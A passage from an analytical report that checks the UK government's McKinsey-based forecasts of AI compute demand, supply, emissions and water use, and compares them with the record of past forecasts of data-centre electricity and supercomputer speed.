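DSIT describes a calculation that runs to 2035 only for business inference. For the other components, McKinsey extrapolated from 2030 in line with global adoption trends or market estimates. With this approach, demand in the medium scenario grows 21% a year from 2025 to 2030, when it reaches 6.3 GW, and then only 9% a year. If it had kept growing at the earlier rate, it would reach 16.5 GW in 2035, well above the high scenario.

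McKinsey built its supply forecast to 2030 from current expansions, announced projects and an estimate of unannounced ones, which it based on Britain's share of investment by the five largest cloud companies. DSIT says the figures after 2030 extrapolate the 2025–2030 growth rate, informed by interviews and the expected growth of the grid. In the medium scenario, a plain extrapolation would take supply from 5.3 GW in 2030 to 15.6 GW in 2035. The published figure for 2035 is 8.5 GW, so judgements about the grid and other limits lowered the forecast by about 7 GW, almost half.

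A slowdown is quite plausible, and the extrapolated figures may prove more accurate than the modelled ones. But the 2035 figures mostly reflect an assumption about when growth will slow, so they are poor evidence of whether it will.

### Three sizes of compute gap

DSIT's summary reports a "compute gap" of 5 GW by 2030, the difference between high demand of 8.5 GW and supply of 3.3 GW. McKinsey's expected case has medium demand of 6.3 GW and the same supply, which gives a gap of 3 GW. But the annex's chart of medium supply shows 5.3 GW in 2030, made up of 3.2 GW of AI capacity and 2.1 GW of other capacity. With medium demand, that leaves a gap of only 1 GW.

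| Gap (GW; negative means spare capacity) | Low demand | Medium demand | High demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030, supply of 3.3 GW | 1.8 | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| 2030, medium supply of 5.3 GW | −0.2 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| 2035, low supply of 5.4 GW | 2.0 | 4.2 | 8.2 |
| 2035, medium supply of 8.5 GW | −1.1 | 1.1 | 5.1 |
| 2035, high supply of 11.0 GW | −3.6 | −1.4 | 2.6 |

The chart's 2035 bars add up to the 8.5 GW in DSIT's table of supply scenarios, so the chart is not a misprint. DSIT's "base" supply of 3.3 GW is most likely the low scenario. Growth from 1.8 GW in 2024 to 3.3 GW in 2030 is 10.6% a year, and five more years at that rate would give 5.5 GW, almost exactly the low figure for 2035. The low scenario assumes that planning and grid delays persist, while the medium one assumes that the delays in connecting to the grid are resolved. On this reading, the gap is about 3 GW if nothing changes and 1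 GW if connections improve, and it would have helped readers if DSIT had given both figures.

Recent project counts don't show which supply figure is better. Computer Weekly's *DSIT gets sums badly wrong on AI datacentre carbon footprint* (2026) puts current capacity at around 1.6 GW, with just over 8 GW in planning or under construction. Developers would have to finish about a fifth of that pipeline by 2030 to reach 3.3 GW, and nearly half to reach 5.3 GW.

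A more serious problem is that the model changes its definition of demand after 2024. In 2024 demand and supply are both 1.8 GW, so the model starts from served demand. In 2025 medium demand rises to 2.4 GW while medium supply stays at 1.8 GW. The model has moved to unconstrained demand, with no stated price, and a quarter of it goes unmet. Nobody can check the unmet part. In November 2026 *Data centres*, a briefing for members of Parliament (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), put British capacity at approximately 2 GW. That fits the medium supply forecast of 2.1 GW for 2026, but no count of buildings can confirm the 2.9 GW of demand.

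Work that British data centres can't take may run abroad, so a gap in domestic capacity doesn't necessarily mean a shortage of compute. DSIT expects Britain's share of world data-centre capacity to fall from 3% in 2024 to 1.5% in 2030. With supply of 3.3 GW, that implies a world total of about 220 GW, and medium demand of 6.3 GW would be 2.9% of it. The 3 GW gap is therefore roughly the extra capacity Britain would need to keep its 2024 share. The case for building this capacity in Britain is strongest for work that has to stay in the country, such as analysing health records. DSIT accepts that current capacity is enough for such work, but gives no separate forecast for it.

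DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) forecasts that the country will need at least 6 GW of "AI-capable" capacity by 2030. In the annex, however, 6.3 GW is the demand for all computing. Working back from 2.4 GW in 2035 at 6% annual growth gives about 1.8 GW for traditional computing in 2030, which leaves 4.5 GW for AI. The 6 GW is therefore probably total demand, labelled as AI-capable capacity. DSIT described McKinsey's figures as preliminary and not an agreed government forecast. Sixteen months later, Clark and colleagues still reported around 6 GW as the government's estimate of need, but for data centres in general.

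### From a forecast to a twentyfold target

The government plans to spend more than £1 billion expanding AIRR, its group of public supercomputers, from 21 to 420 AI exaFLOPS by 2030. (An exaFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations a second.) DSIT justifies the twentyfold target with the high scenario of McKinsey's forecast, in which public-sector demand for AI compute rises up to 22-fold between 2024 and 2030. DSIT equates that rise to an additional 420 exaFLOPS.

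The government made its target public before the forecast. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* (2025) notes that the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 had already announced a twentyfold increase in public compute. DSIT may have seen McKinsey's early results by then. If not, the forecast supplied a reason for a number ministers had already chosen.

The forecast also concerns different users from AIRR's. The public-sector demand McKinsey forecasts is mainly inference in healthcare. AIRR provides computing time to researchers, start-ups, the AI Security Institute and the government's Sovereign AI unit, mostly for projects of limited length. A hospital that reads scans with AI every day needs a permanent service and would more likely buy it from a cloud company.

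The starting point looks wrong as well. If a 22-fold rise adds 420 exaFLOPS, demand began at 20 exaFLOPS, which is almost exactly what AIRR's machines can supply. DSIT puts those machines at less than 0.01 GW, but its chart shows public-sector demand of 0.1 GW in 2025. The chart also shows that demand only doubling, to 0.2 GW, by 2030. The 22-fold figure seems to come from comparing what the whole public sector will need with what two supercomputers provide now.

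Even the match between 420 exaFLOPS of demand and 420 of supply may arise only because the two figures count chip performance differently. Isambard-AI supplies nearly all of AIRR's 21 exaFLOPS with about 5,500 chips, or roughly 3.8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, which is the doubled rate from Nvidia's data sheets. McKinsey's 420 exaFLOPS for 0.2 GW works out at 2.1 × 10¹⁵ per kilowatt. DSIT treats a kilowatt as one GPU, so McKinsey's figure is close to an H100's ordinary rate. If the two figures do use different rates, the expanded AIRR would meet only about half of the demand.

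McKinsey's ratio also doesn't account for improvements in chip efficiency. If efficiency rises 33% a year, the lower figure EPRI uses, 0.2 GW in 2030 would supply about four times as many operations as it does today. A target based on the gigawatt figure would then be about 1,700 exaFLOPS, while meeting the exaFLOPS figure would take only about 0.05 GW. This doesn't show that a twentyfold expansion is the wrong size. Full machines and oversubscribed calls are a reasonable argument for a bigger AIRR, but they don't show that it should be twenty times bigger.

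### The corrected emissions

DSIT multiplied McKinsey's demand figures by environmental coefficients to estimate greenhouse gas emissions and water use. It published the first results in July 2025 and replaced them in April 2026.

| | July 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from UK AI compute | 0.025–0.142 million tonnes of CO₂ by 2035 | 34–123 million tonnes over 2025–2035 |
| Share of UK projected emissions | below 0.05% | 0.9–3.4% |
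| Water | 1.1–1.9 trillion m³, cumulative to 2035 | 0.1–0.5 trillion m³ a year in 2035 |

The journalist Gabbatiss (2026) found the problem with a short calculation in *CO2 from UK data centres could be ‘hundreds of times’ higher*. At an assumed load factor (average draw divided by capacity) of 90%, 11.2 GW of AI data centres would use 88 TWh a year. DSIT's estimate of 0.142 million tonnes of CO₂ would then imply 1.6 grams per kilowatt-hour, whereas the government aims for 50 grams across the grid in 2030. If gas supplied 5% of the power, emissions would be around 2 million tonnes a year. DSIT deleted the estimate after Gabbatiss contacted the department.

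DSIT's *Compute Evidence Annex* (2026) lists the changes and attributes them to "new analysis" under a routine review. Computer Weekly concluded that the old figures were annual and the new ones cover ten years, which makes the real increase about a hundredfold.

The original chart suggests a simpler mistake. In the July 2025 version, DSIT plotted emissions for 2025–2035 on an axis that ran to 160,000 and labelled it in thousands. If the unit was thousands of tonnes, the bars run from about 25 to 142 million tonnes, close to the new totals of 34 to 123 million. Whoever wrote the text probably read thousands of tonnes as tonnes, then compared a ten-year total with one year's national emissions. In that case the model hardly changed between the versions, and the first text was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. DSIT has not confirmed this and declined to give Gabbatiss more information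 about its analysis.

### Testing the water figure

The water estimate still looks wrong after the correction because of the size of the numbers. The original text, which gave trillions of cubic metres, agreed with the original chart, whose axis ran to 3,500,000 million cubic metres, or 3.5 trillion.

In *AI's thirst for water*, the UK government says AI is projected to use 6.6 billion cubic metres of water a year worldwide by 2027, more than half of the UK's total use. So the UK uses less than about 13 billion cubic metres a year. In *Water use in AI and Data Centres*, a report for a government sustainability group, Kenny cites a projected national shortfall of nearly 5 billion litres a day by 2050. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, reports the water industry's estimate that data centres use about 6.6 million litres a day, which could rise to 19.8 million if capacity trebles by 2030.

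| Water | Billion m³ a year |
|---|---|
| UK AI compute in 2035, according to DSIT | 100–500 |
| All water use in the UK | less than about 13 |
| AI worldwide in 2027 | up to 6.6 |
| Projected UK shortfall in 2050 | 1.8 |
| UK data centres if capacity trebles | 0.007 |
| UK data centres now | 0.002 |

DSIT's figures imply that British AI would use 8 to 38 times as much water as the whole country, which is also physically impossible. DSIT attributes most of the water to direct cooling. Evaporating a litre takes about 0.68 kWh of heat, so removing one kilowatt-hour of heat can consume at most about 1.5 litres. For 88 TWh the limit is 0.13 billion cubic metres a year, and DSIT's lower figure is more than 700 times that.

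If the water estimate contains the same thousandfold slip as the emissions, the true range is 0.1 to 0.5 billion cubic metres. The top of that range would still exceed the physical limit if it were one year's use. But DSIT labels the chart as cumulative, although the text calls the figure annual. Spread over ten years, the range becomes 10 to 50 million cubic metres a year. Scaling the industry's current estimate to 13.6 GW gives about 18 million, so the model probably produced a cumulative total a thousand times smaller than the published figure. Bambridge's news report, *UK quietly increases AI emissions forecast 100-fold* (2026), repeated the trillions without comment, though its subject was an error in the same document.

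### Questions for other national estimates

Most governments publish less than the United Kingdom does, so a reader elsewhere will often have only a headline figure. The first questions are which demand and supply scenarios produced it and what the other pairings give. If the figure shows a shortage, the next questions are whether work could move abroad and at what price users would want the missing capacity.

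A reader can convert any total in gigawatts into money, chips or water per kilowatt-hour with a few multiplications and no access to the model. These checks would have caught both of DSIT's environmental errors before publication. Published conversions need checking too. DSIT equates 1 GW with about a million high-end GPUs by assuming that each draws 1,000 watts and that all the power goes to the chips, whereas the earlier worked example found that 1 GW would power only 479,000 in current racks. DSIT also attributes 945 TWh in 2030 to AI-optimised data centres, but that figure is the International Energy Agency's projection for all data centres.

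The estimate depends as much on its inputs as on its arithmetic. Many of DSIT's notes cite only an internal McKinsey analysis. Its listed sources include chip-shipment data, Epoch AI's estimates and *Situational Awareness*, an essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner that argues for very rapid AI progress. For DSIT's own literature review, staff cross-referenced and merged answers from four AI research tools. A government that commissions such a model should publish its adoption rates, cost per watt and national share of world shipments, so that outsiders can rerun it with the next year's data.

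## How past forecasts of data-centre electricity turned out

Hardly any forecasts of AI compute are old enough to judge. Forecasts of the electricity that computers and data centres would use date back to the late 1990s and used some of the same methods, mainly trend extrapolation and counts of shipped servers. These older forecasts show how large the errors can get, even when the arithmetic is correct.

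### Measuring the error

Let F be the forecast for some year and A the amount actually used in that year. The ratio F ÷ A gives the size and direction of the error. A ratio of 1.5 means that the forecast was 50% too high. Distant forecasts have more time to go wrong, so a fair comparison spreads the error over the horizon h, the number of years between the forecaster's last year of data and the target year:

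error per year = (F ÷ A)^(1/h) − 1.

If a forecaster expects demand to grow 7% a year and it grows 3%, the forecast rises relative to actual demand by 1.07 ÷ 1.03 − 1, or 3.9%, each year. It is 46% too high after ten years and more than double actual demand after twenty.

It also matters whether the outcome fell inside the forecaster's published range. A wide enough range will contain almost any outcome, so a forecaster deserves more credit when a narrow range contains the outcome than when a wide one does.

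A ratio near 1 can hide two errors that cancel out, because forecasters rarely know even the current total precisely. It helps to separate them:

F ÷ A = (B_F ÷ B_A) × (G_F ÷ G_A).

B_F is the starting value the forecaster used, and B_A is the best later estimate for the same year. G_F is the growth the forecaster expected, as a multiple of the starting value, and G_A is the actual growth.

### Reactors for demand that never came

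The most expensive over-forecast of this kind was of electricity demand in the Pacific Northwest, and did not involve computers. By around 1970, demand there had grown 7% a year for two decades, and forecasters assumed this growth would continue. At that rate, demand would double about every ten years, leaving the region seriously short of power by the 1980s. The Washington Public Power Supply System, a public agency that built power stations for local utilities, therefore began work on five nuclear plants.

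The energy shocks of the mid-1970s ended the trend. According to *Why data center growth forecasts are essential* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, demand fell far short of the forecasts and the agency finished only one of the five plants. In July 1983 the agency announced it could not repay $2.25 billion of bonds, the largest default of its kind in US history. The bonds lost nearly 90% of their value, and some customers in the region still pay for reactors that never produced power.

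Much of the harm came from the forecasts' long horizons. An error compounding at 3.9% a year makes a forecast 12% too high after three years, which a utility can correct for by delaying its next project. After fifteen years it is 77% too high, and a utility that builds nuclear plants has to commit its money about that far ahead.

Underestimating demand can also cause harm. In August 2020, demand in California exceeded planners' targets during a heat wave, and grid operators ordered cuts that left nearly half a million people without power. Planners who fear blackouts have a reason to make high forecasts. In Berkeley Lab's December 2024 report, Shehabi, Smith and colleagues cite 2018 research which found that US utilities had consistently overestimated both peak and average demand. Utilities' recent underestimate of demand from the first wave of data centres is an exception.

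### Half of the country's electricity

In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills claimed in a *Forbes* article, "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming", that computers would soon use half of US electricity. Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher then at Stanford University, estimated in *Growth in Data Center Electricity Use 2005 to 2010* (2011) that US data centres used 67 to 86 TWh in 2010, about 2% of the country's total of 3,884 TWh. His estimate leaves out desktop computers and office equipment, so we can't use it to calculate exactly how far off the forecast was. But for the forecast to be within a factor of two in 2010, computers outside data centres would have had to use almost twelve times as much electricity as data centres did.

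Koomey calls the claims "erroneous in every important respect" and says that Huber and Mills greatly overestimated how much electricity computers were already using. Their starting value B_F was therefore too high, whatever growth they assumed. Their article did lead researchers to measure computers' electricity use properly, and the later forecasts are based on that work.

### The 2007 forecast of a near doubling

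US data centres roughly doubled their electricity use between 2000 and 2006, and Congress asked for a study. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2007) estimated that data centres had used 61 TWh in 2006 and could use more than 100 TWh in 2011 if recent efficiency trends continued. A later fact sheet from the US Department of Energy implies a forecast of 107 TWh. Berkeley Lab led the study team, which used a shipment model much like the lab's current one. The forecast covered only five years because shipment forecasts went no further. The EPA expected data centres' peak load to rise from 7 GW to 12 GW, which would have required ten more power plants.

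Koomey's 2011 study found that data-centre electricity use grew by only about 36% between 2005 and 2010, reaching 67 to 86 TWh. Koomey estimated that forecasters in 2007 would have expected 107.9 TWh for 2010, which is 41% above the middle of that range. This estimate matches the EPA's scenario in which historical trends continued. The EPA's main scenario, which assumed some efficiency gains, passes through about 96 TWh in 2010, 25% above the middle of the range.

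| US data centres in 2010 | TWh |
|---|---|
| Expected in 2007 (Koomey's reconstruction) | 107.9 |
| With the actual number of servers and a PUE of 1.92 instead of 2.0 | 85.6 |
| Also with no growth in electricity per server since 2005, and a PUE of 1.83 | 67.1 |

Most of the error came from the number of servers. In 2007 IDC, which still supplies Berkeley Lab's shipment data, expected 15.4 million ordinary "volume" servers in the United States in 2010, 34% more than the later count of 11.5 million. Buyers cut back in the recession after the 2008 financial crisis and adopted virtualisation, which lets one physical server do the work of several by running them as separate programs.

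Koomey concludes that the smaller number of servers mattered more than the efficiency improvements the EPA had hoped for. The two overlap, however, since virtualisation is an efficiency gain that appears in the statistics as fewer servers bought. No model of servers could have predicted the recession, and nobody can say how much of the shortfall would have occurred without it.

The EPA had published three further scenarios, in which better practice would cut 2011 use by 23, 60 or 74 TWh. The outcome was close to the first, though partly by coincidence, as Koomey points out. For that reason, and because the scenarios were meant to show what policy could save, they should not count as a range that contained the outcome.

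### What efficiency did between 2010 and 2018

Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, measured how far efficiency had offset growth in computing worldwide. Computing, measured in compute instances (the virtual machines that physical servers host), was 6.5 times as great in 2018 as in 2010. Over the same period, data centres' electricity use rose about 6%, from 194 to 205 TWh. Koomey, a co-author, summarised the results in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (2020).

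Several efficiency gains kept total electricity use nearly flat. The number of servers needed per workload fell by a factor of five, so a 6.5-fold increase in work required only 30% more servers. The energy servers used per unit of computing fell by a factor of four, and the energy used per terabyte stored fell almost tenfold. PUE fell by 25%. Overall, the energy used per compute instance fell by around 20% a year.

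Anyone who extrapolated from the growth in computing had to guess the 20% figure, and small differences in that guess have large effects over eight years.

| Assumed yearly fall in energy per compute instance | Implied world use in 2018 (TWh) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1,261 |
| 10% | 543 |
| 15% | 344 |
| 20% | 212 |

A forecast that predicted the growth in computing exactly, but assumed efficiency would improve by 15% a year instead of 20%, would have overestimated electricity use by more than 60%.

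In 2015, Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler published scenarios for world electricity use, based on device sales, data traffic and assumed efficiency gains. In their worst case, communication technology, including phones, computers and networks as well as data centres, would use 51% of the world's electricity in 2030. The IEA now expects data centres to use around 3% that year, so the other equipment would have to use about sixteen times as much as data centres for the total to reach 51%. Andrae and Edler made this outcome conditional on efficiency improving too little to prevent it, and many people who repeated the 51% left out the condition. A worst case is a poor test of a forecaster's judgement, but this one shows how wide the range of a fifteen-year forecast can become when forecasters are free to choose the efficiency rate.

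Masanet and colleagues criticised several often-cited "simplistic" analyses of this type, but their own forecast has held up less well. They calculated that existing efficiency potential could keep electricity use roughly constant through the next doubling of computing if policymakers and industry kept pushing for efficiency. At the 2010–2018 growth rate, computing doubles in about three years, so the forecast ran to around 2021. According to Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*, the IEA later estimated that electricity use had grown 12% a year over the five years to 2024. Some of that growth probably came before 2021. Compute instances were also becoming a poor measure of computing because they don't capture accelerators' work.

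### The plateau that ended

By 2016 the efficiency gains were well known, and Berkeley Lab included them in its forecast. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2016) estimated that US data centres had used 70 TWh in 2014 and projected 73 TWh for 2020. It assumed that server shipments would keep growing 3% a year, as they had since 2010, down from 15% a year between 2000 and 2005. It also calculated that data centres would have used nearly 200 TWh in 2020 if efficiency had stopped improving in 2010, with servers working at 14% of capacity and drawing 59% of their maximum power while idle.

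Actual use was already above the forecast in 2018, at 76 TWh, and rose to 176 TWh in 2023. The laboratory's 2024 report shows 2020 only in a chart, but its text gives growth of about 7% a year from 2014 to 2018 and 18% a year from 2018 to 2023. Applying these rates to the 2018 figure gives 87 to 106 TWh for 2020, so the forecast was between 0.7 and 0.84 times actual use.

None of the 2016 projections came close to actual use. The main case, 73 TWh, was the highest, because every alternative assumed more efficiency, with the lowest reaching about 40 TWh. Like the EPA's scenarios, the alternatives showed possible savings but did not allow for unexpectedly high demand. On the report's last page, the forecasters warned that the success of efficiency measures might prove "simply a plateau" before growth resumed, because PUE and server utilisation can improve only so far, but they gave no numbers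 for that case.

Berkeley Lab's 2024 report attributes the forecast error to the failure to anticipate AI. GPU servers became a significant part of the stock from 2017 and explain most of the later surge in electricity use, but they may explain less of the growth in the first few years. Smith and colleagues count 16.3 million servers in 2018, almost all of them conventional, and according to the 2024 report the total number of servers also began growing again in 2017. Each GPU server uses far more power than a conventional one, so even a small number matters, but ordinary computing probably caused some of the error by 2018.

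The 2007 and 2016 forecasts both went wrong by extending the trend of their time just before it changed, as Shehabi (2025) shows in *2024 U.S. Data Center Energy Use Report*, a talk on the laboratory's record. In 2007, electricity use had just doubled, and the forecasters expected it to double again. In 2016, it had been nearly flat since 2008, and they expected it to stay flat. OpenAI's 2018 trend in training compute similarly extended a period of unusually fast growth that was already ending.

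### The International Energy Agency's range for 2026

In January 2024 the IEA forecast that the world's data centres, AI and cryptocurrencies would use between 620 and 1,050 TWh in total in 2026. Its base case was just over 800 TWh, up from 460 TWh in 2022, according to Open Legal Blog Archive's *The IEA Electricity 2024* (2024). The final figure for 2026 will not be available until next year, but recent data allow a good estimate.

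The IEA puts data centres' electricity use at 485 TWh in 2025. Its *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports a 17% rise that year. Another 17% rise would bring use to 567 TWh in 2026, while the steady growth needed to reach the agency's 950 TWh in 2030 would bring it to 555 TWh. Both figures are below the bottom of the 2024 forecast's range, so the forecast looks like a clear miss, but it included cryptocurrency mining, which the newer figures leave out.

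There are two rough estimates of how much to add for mining. If data centres used 415 TWh in 2024 and their use had been growing 12% a year, they used about 330 TWh in 2022, which leaves 130 TWh of the original 460 for mining. Berkeley Lab's 2024 report cites a US government estimate of about 70 TWh for American mining in 2023 and assumes that the United States has 35% of the world's total, which implies 200 TWh worldwide. If mining has not changed much since, the total for 2026 will be around 690 to 770 TWh, which is inside the forecast range and would make the base case 4% to 16% too high.

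By July 2024 the agency was also publishing figures without cryptocurrencies, which allow a cleaner test of its revised forecast. *Data centres' energy demand is increasing finds IEA* (Jones, 2024) reports that the agency estimated data centres had used 1–1.3% of the world's electricity in 2022 and projected 1.5–3% for 2026. The 555 to 567 TWh expected for 2026 is about 1.9% of a world total of roughly 29,000 TWh, which is in the lower half of the projected range. However, the top of that range is twice the bottom, so it would not have been much use to a planner.

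The IEA's American figure shows how errors can cancel. S&P Global (2024) reports that the agency expected US data centres to grow from 200 TWh in 2022 to almost 260 TWh in 2026. Berkeley Lab's current reference case implies about 295 TWh for 2026, so the forecast looks only 12% too low. But the 200 TWh starting value was too high. Berkeley Lab's estimates put 2022 at around 150 TWh, which means that use will have roughly doubled in four years while the IEA expected growth of 30%. If the agency had started from the right place with the same growth rate, it would have forecast about 195 TWh, a third too low. (If its American figure included cryptocurrency mining, the miss is larger still.)

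### The record so far

| Forecast, with last data and target year | Forecast | Outcome | Ratio | Error per year | Inside the range? | Main cause of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific Northwest demand, about 1970 for the 1980s | 7% growth a year | far less | above 1 | | | extended a trend that the energy shocks ended |
| Huber and Mills, 1999 for about 2010 | half of US electricity | about 2% for data centres, more for all computers | well above 2 | | | overestimated current use |
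| EPA main case, 2006 for 2011 | 107 TWh | about 68 TWh | 1.6 | +9% | no, below both baselines | virtualisation and recession |
| Berkeley Lab, 2014 for 2020 | 73 TWh | 87–106 TWh | 0.7–0.84 | −3% to −6% | no, above | new growth in servers, especially for AI |
| IEA, world with cryptocurrencies, 2022 for 2026 | just over 800 TWh | about 690–770 TWh, provisional | 1.04–1.16 | +1% to +4% | yes | small error, partly from uncertain mining |
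| IEA, United States, 2022 for 2026 | almost 260 TWh | about 295 TWh, provisional | 0.88 | −3% | | missed AI growth, but started too high |

The table's outcome for the EPA forecast comes from Berkeley Lab's 2016 report, which estimated that electricity use grew by about 4% between 2010 and 2014. That puts use in 2011 at 68 TWh.

People remember failed forecasts, so a list like this one probably makes forecasters look worse than they were. In January 2010, for example, IDC expected almost no growth in the number of servers up to 2013, and Koomey took this as a sign that electricity use would keep growing slowly, which it did.

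### Outcomes that keep changing

No one meters the total electricity use of the country's data centres. AGCI's *March 2020 Research Review* (2020) notes that governments do not compile official statistics on data-centre electricity, nationally or globally, so researchers have to model it. The "outcome" in every ratio above is therefore also an estimate, which researchers revise.

| | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
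|---|---|---|
| US, 2010 | 67–86 TWh (Koomey, 2011) | 67 TWh (implied by Berkeley Lab, 2016) |
| US, 2014 | 70 TWh (Berkeley Lab, 2016) | 58 TWh (Berkeley Lab, 2024) |
| World, 2020 | 196–400 TWh (two research groups) | about 260 TWh (implied by the IEA, 2025) |

Berkeley Lab cut its estimate for 2014 by 17% between its two reports. The 2024 report attributes the cut to newer data showing that slightly fewer servers had shipped, and that more of them were in small, lightly used server rooms, than the forecasters had assumed. The researchers also assumed more efficient cooling, which lowered PUE. Models that count equipment can still rely on extrapolation. In the older model, the researchers had extended a growth rate in the power of the largest servers over many years and arrived at wattages that no manufacturer ever built.

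The revision makes the EPA's 2007 forecast look less accurate. If data centres used 58 TWh in 2014, 4% more than in 2010, they used about 56 TWh in 2011, and the forecast's main case was 90% too high rather than 57%. Some of that error comes from the forecast's starting point, because the 2006 figure would presumably also fall if recalculated.

The global estimates differ even more. *How much energy do data centers use* describes a review by David Mytton and Masaō Ashtine of 258 estimates from 46 publications. They judged only two research groups' global models credible, Masanet's and that of the Borderstep Institute in Germany. An earlier version of Mytton's page gives 2020 estimates of 196 TWh from Masanet's group and 400 TWh from Borderstep. A forecast of 400 TWh for that year would have matched Borderstep's estimate but been about twice Masanet's.

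The same people also tend to make the forecasts and check them later. Koomey, Masanet and Shehabi all worked on the EPA's 2007 study and on later estimates that tested it, and IDC supplied server data for both. This makes the comparison consistent, but errors that affect the forecast and the later estimate equally don't show up in the ratio between them. For example, IDC's counts left out the servers Google built for itself, which Koomey guessed at 900,000 in 2010. They probably also missed many "comatose" servers, which use electricity but do no work and, according to anecdotal reports, make up 10–30% of the machines in many data centres.

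### Size and direction by method and horizon

The largest errors came from extrapolating trends, and all were overestimates because people mostly extrapolate when something is growing fast. These forecasts usually looked ahead a decade or more, long enough for a modest error in the growth rate to double the result. Extrapolating the amount of computing and assuming a rate of efficiency improvement adds a second growth rate that could be wrong.

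Shipment models did better but still missed by a lot at five or six years. The EPA's forecast was too high by a factor of 1.6, and Berkeley Lab's was too low by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4. Much of the apparent difference in accuracy comes from their starting values, and their errors in growth were similar in size. Berkeley Lab's 2014 figure was 21% too high, which offset part of its underestimate of growth. It forecast growth of 4% in six years, but use grew by 50% to 80%, an error of 6% to 9% a year. The EPA's starting value was only about 8% too high, judging by Berkeley Lab's 2016 figures, and correcting for that leaves an overestimate of growth of about 8% a year.

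There is less evidence about shorter-term forecasts. The IEA's four-year world forecast came within about 16%, but its forecast for the United States is a third too low once its starting value is corrected. Even estimates for the year in which a report appears are uncertain, and Berkeley Lab, for example, later lowered its 2024 figure.

Forecasts made after fast growth were usually too high, and the one made after a flat period was too low. The exception is the IEA's forecast for the United States, which was made after growth had already picked up and was still too low. Six forecasts, several from overlapping teams, are too few to establish a statistical rule. But the trend in US data-centre electricity use has changed about twice since 2000, around 2008 and around 2017, and roughly half of all five-year periods beginning between 2000 and 2019 include one of those changes. A forecaster who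 extends the current trend five years ahead should therefore expect to be badly wrong about half the time.

Current forecasts come after several years of fast growth, so the record suggests that they are more likely to be too high. This conclusion depends on operators still having as much waste to remove as they had in 2007. They have much less in cooling. Cutting PUE from 2.0 to 1.0 would have halved a data centre's electricity use, but cutting it from the 1.14 of new AI facilities to 1.0 would save only 12%. Idle servers offer more room for savings. Berkeley Lab currently assumes that inference servers work at 20% of capacity, not far above the 14% average for all servers in 2010, before operators spent a decade consolidating them. Shehabi warns, however, that developers currently use gains in GPU efficiency to build larger models, so a saving of the same size might not reduce electricity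 use this time.

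## How past forecasts about supercomputers turned out

Supercomputers are very large machines that scientists use to simulate weather, materials and nuclear weapons. Since the first computers, people have tried to forecast either how much computing a country needs or how fast the largest machine will be in a given year. Both approaches have failed badly, for different reasons.

### Three computers for Britain

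The most famous forecast of demand for computers, that the world would want about five, is usually credited to Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, but according to the website Aldermary there is no record of him saying it. A similar British remark has a better source. In 1950 Lord Bowden joined Ferranti, which was finishing England's first commercially built computer. He went to see the mathematician Douglas Hartree, who had built the country's first differential analysers, an earlier kind of calculating machine. By Bowden's account, Hartree thought that three computers then under construction, in Cambridge, Teddington and Manchester, could do all the calculations Britain would ever need.

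*Three digital computers*, a post on a linguists' mailing list, traces the story to a lecture Bowden gave on 2 May 1969, so the evidence is one man's memory of a conversation almost twenty years earlier. The opinion was not unusual, though. According to *Alan Turing, Father of the Modern Computer*, Turing's employers at Teddington expected a single machine to meet the computing needs of "the whole country".

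Hartree counted only the calculations that scientists and engineers in 1950 were already doing by slower means. Three machines may well have been enough for those users for a few years. He left out the hours for new users, which are a term in the survey formula given earlier. He also assumed, at least implicitly, that computers would stay so expensive that only a few institutions could own one, so his estimate was one point on the demand curve D(p).

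Hartree had already met a new kind of user, the catering firm J. Lyons. According to the LEO Computers Society's *Douglas Hartree*, Lyons went looking in 1947 for a machine to do its accounts, and Hartree invited its staff to Cambridge. Lyons went on to build its own computer, LEO. Each payslip needs little arithmetic, but a large employer has thousands of them every week. The later reviews of scientists' needs also overlooked this kind of demand.

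### How the TOP500 line was drawn

Forecasts about supercomputers are easier to check because the machines have been measured with the same test for 33 years. The TOP500 list ranks the 500 fastest machines whose owners submit a result. TOP500's *El Capitan Retains #1 as JUPITER Becomes Europe's First Exascale System* reports that the list began as an exercise for a small German conference in June 1993. It now appears every June and November.

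The test, High Performance Linpack (HPL), solves n linear equations in n unknowns, with n usually in the millions. The score is

speed = (2/3 × n³ + 2 × n²) ÷ time taken,

in operations per second, or flops. The arithmetic is 64-bit, which keeps about 16 significant digits.

For decades, the speeds of the fastest supercomputers rose in nearly a straight line on a log scale. In the talk *Exascale Computing*, Intel engineer Borkar (2013) marked the thousandfold steps on such a chart as 12 years from gigaflops to teraflops, 11 from teraflops to petaflops, and 10 from petaflops to exaflops (10¹⁸ calculations a second). A thousandfold gain requires growth of 1.87x a year over 11 years, or 2.0x a year over 10. The American machine Roadrunner passed one petaflop in 2008, so a 10-year step put the first exaflop machine in 2018.

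### The exaflop forecast

The US defence research agency DARPA wanted an exaflop machine even sooner. In 2007 it asked a group led by the computer scientist Peter Kogge whether one was possible by 2015. Kogge wrote in IEEE Spectrum (2011) that this allowed half the time the last thousandfold advance had taken. In its 2008 report, the group called current technology trends "insufficient", according to Scientific Computing's *Power a Major Hurdle on Road to Exascale*.

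American government laboratories then planned for an exascale supercomputer in 2018. *Exascale Computing Technology Challenges* (Shalf, Dosanjh and Morrison, 2011) listed that date as a design constraint, along with a price under $200 million and power under 20 MW. The date was partly a forecast and partly a goal, so it is a slightly unfair test of foresight.

The forecast was almost exactly right at its halfway point in June 2013, when the fastest supercomputer, China's Tianhe-2, ran at 33.9 petaflops, 33 times Roadrunner's speed. The next 33-fold gain took nine years instead of the predicted five. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, reached 1.1 exaflops in June 2022.

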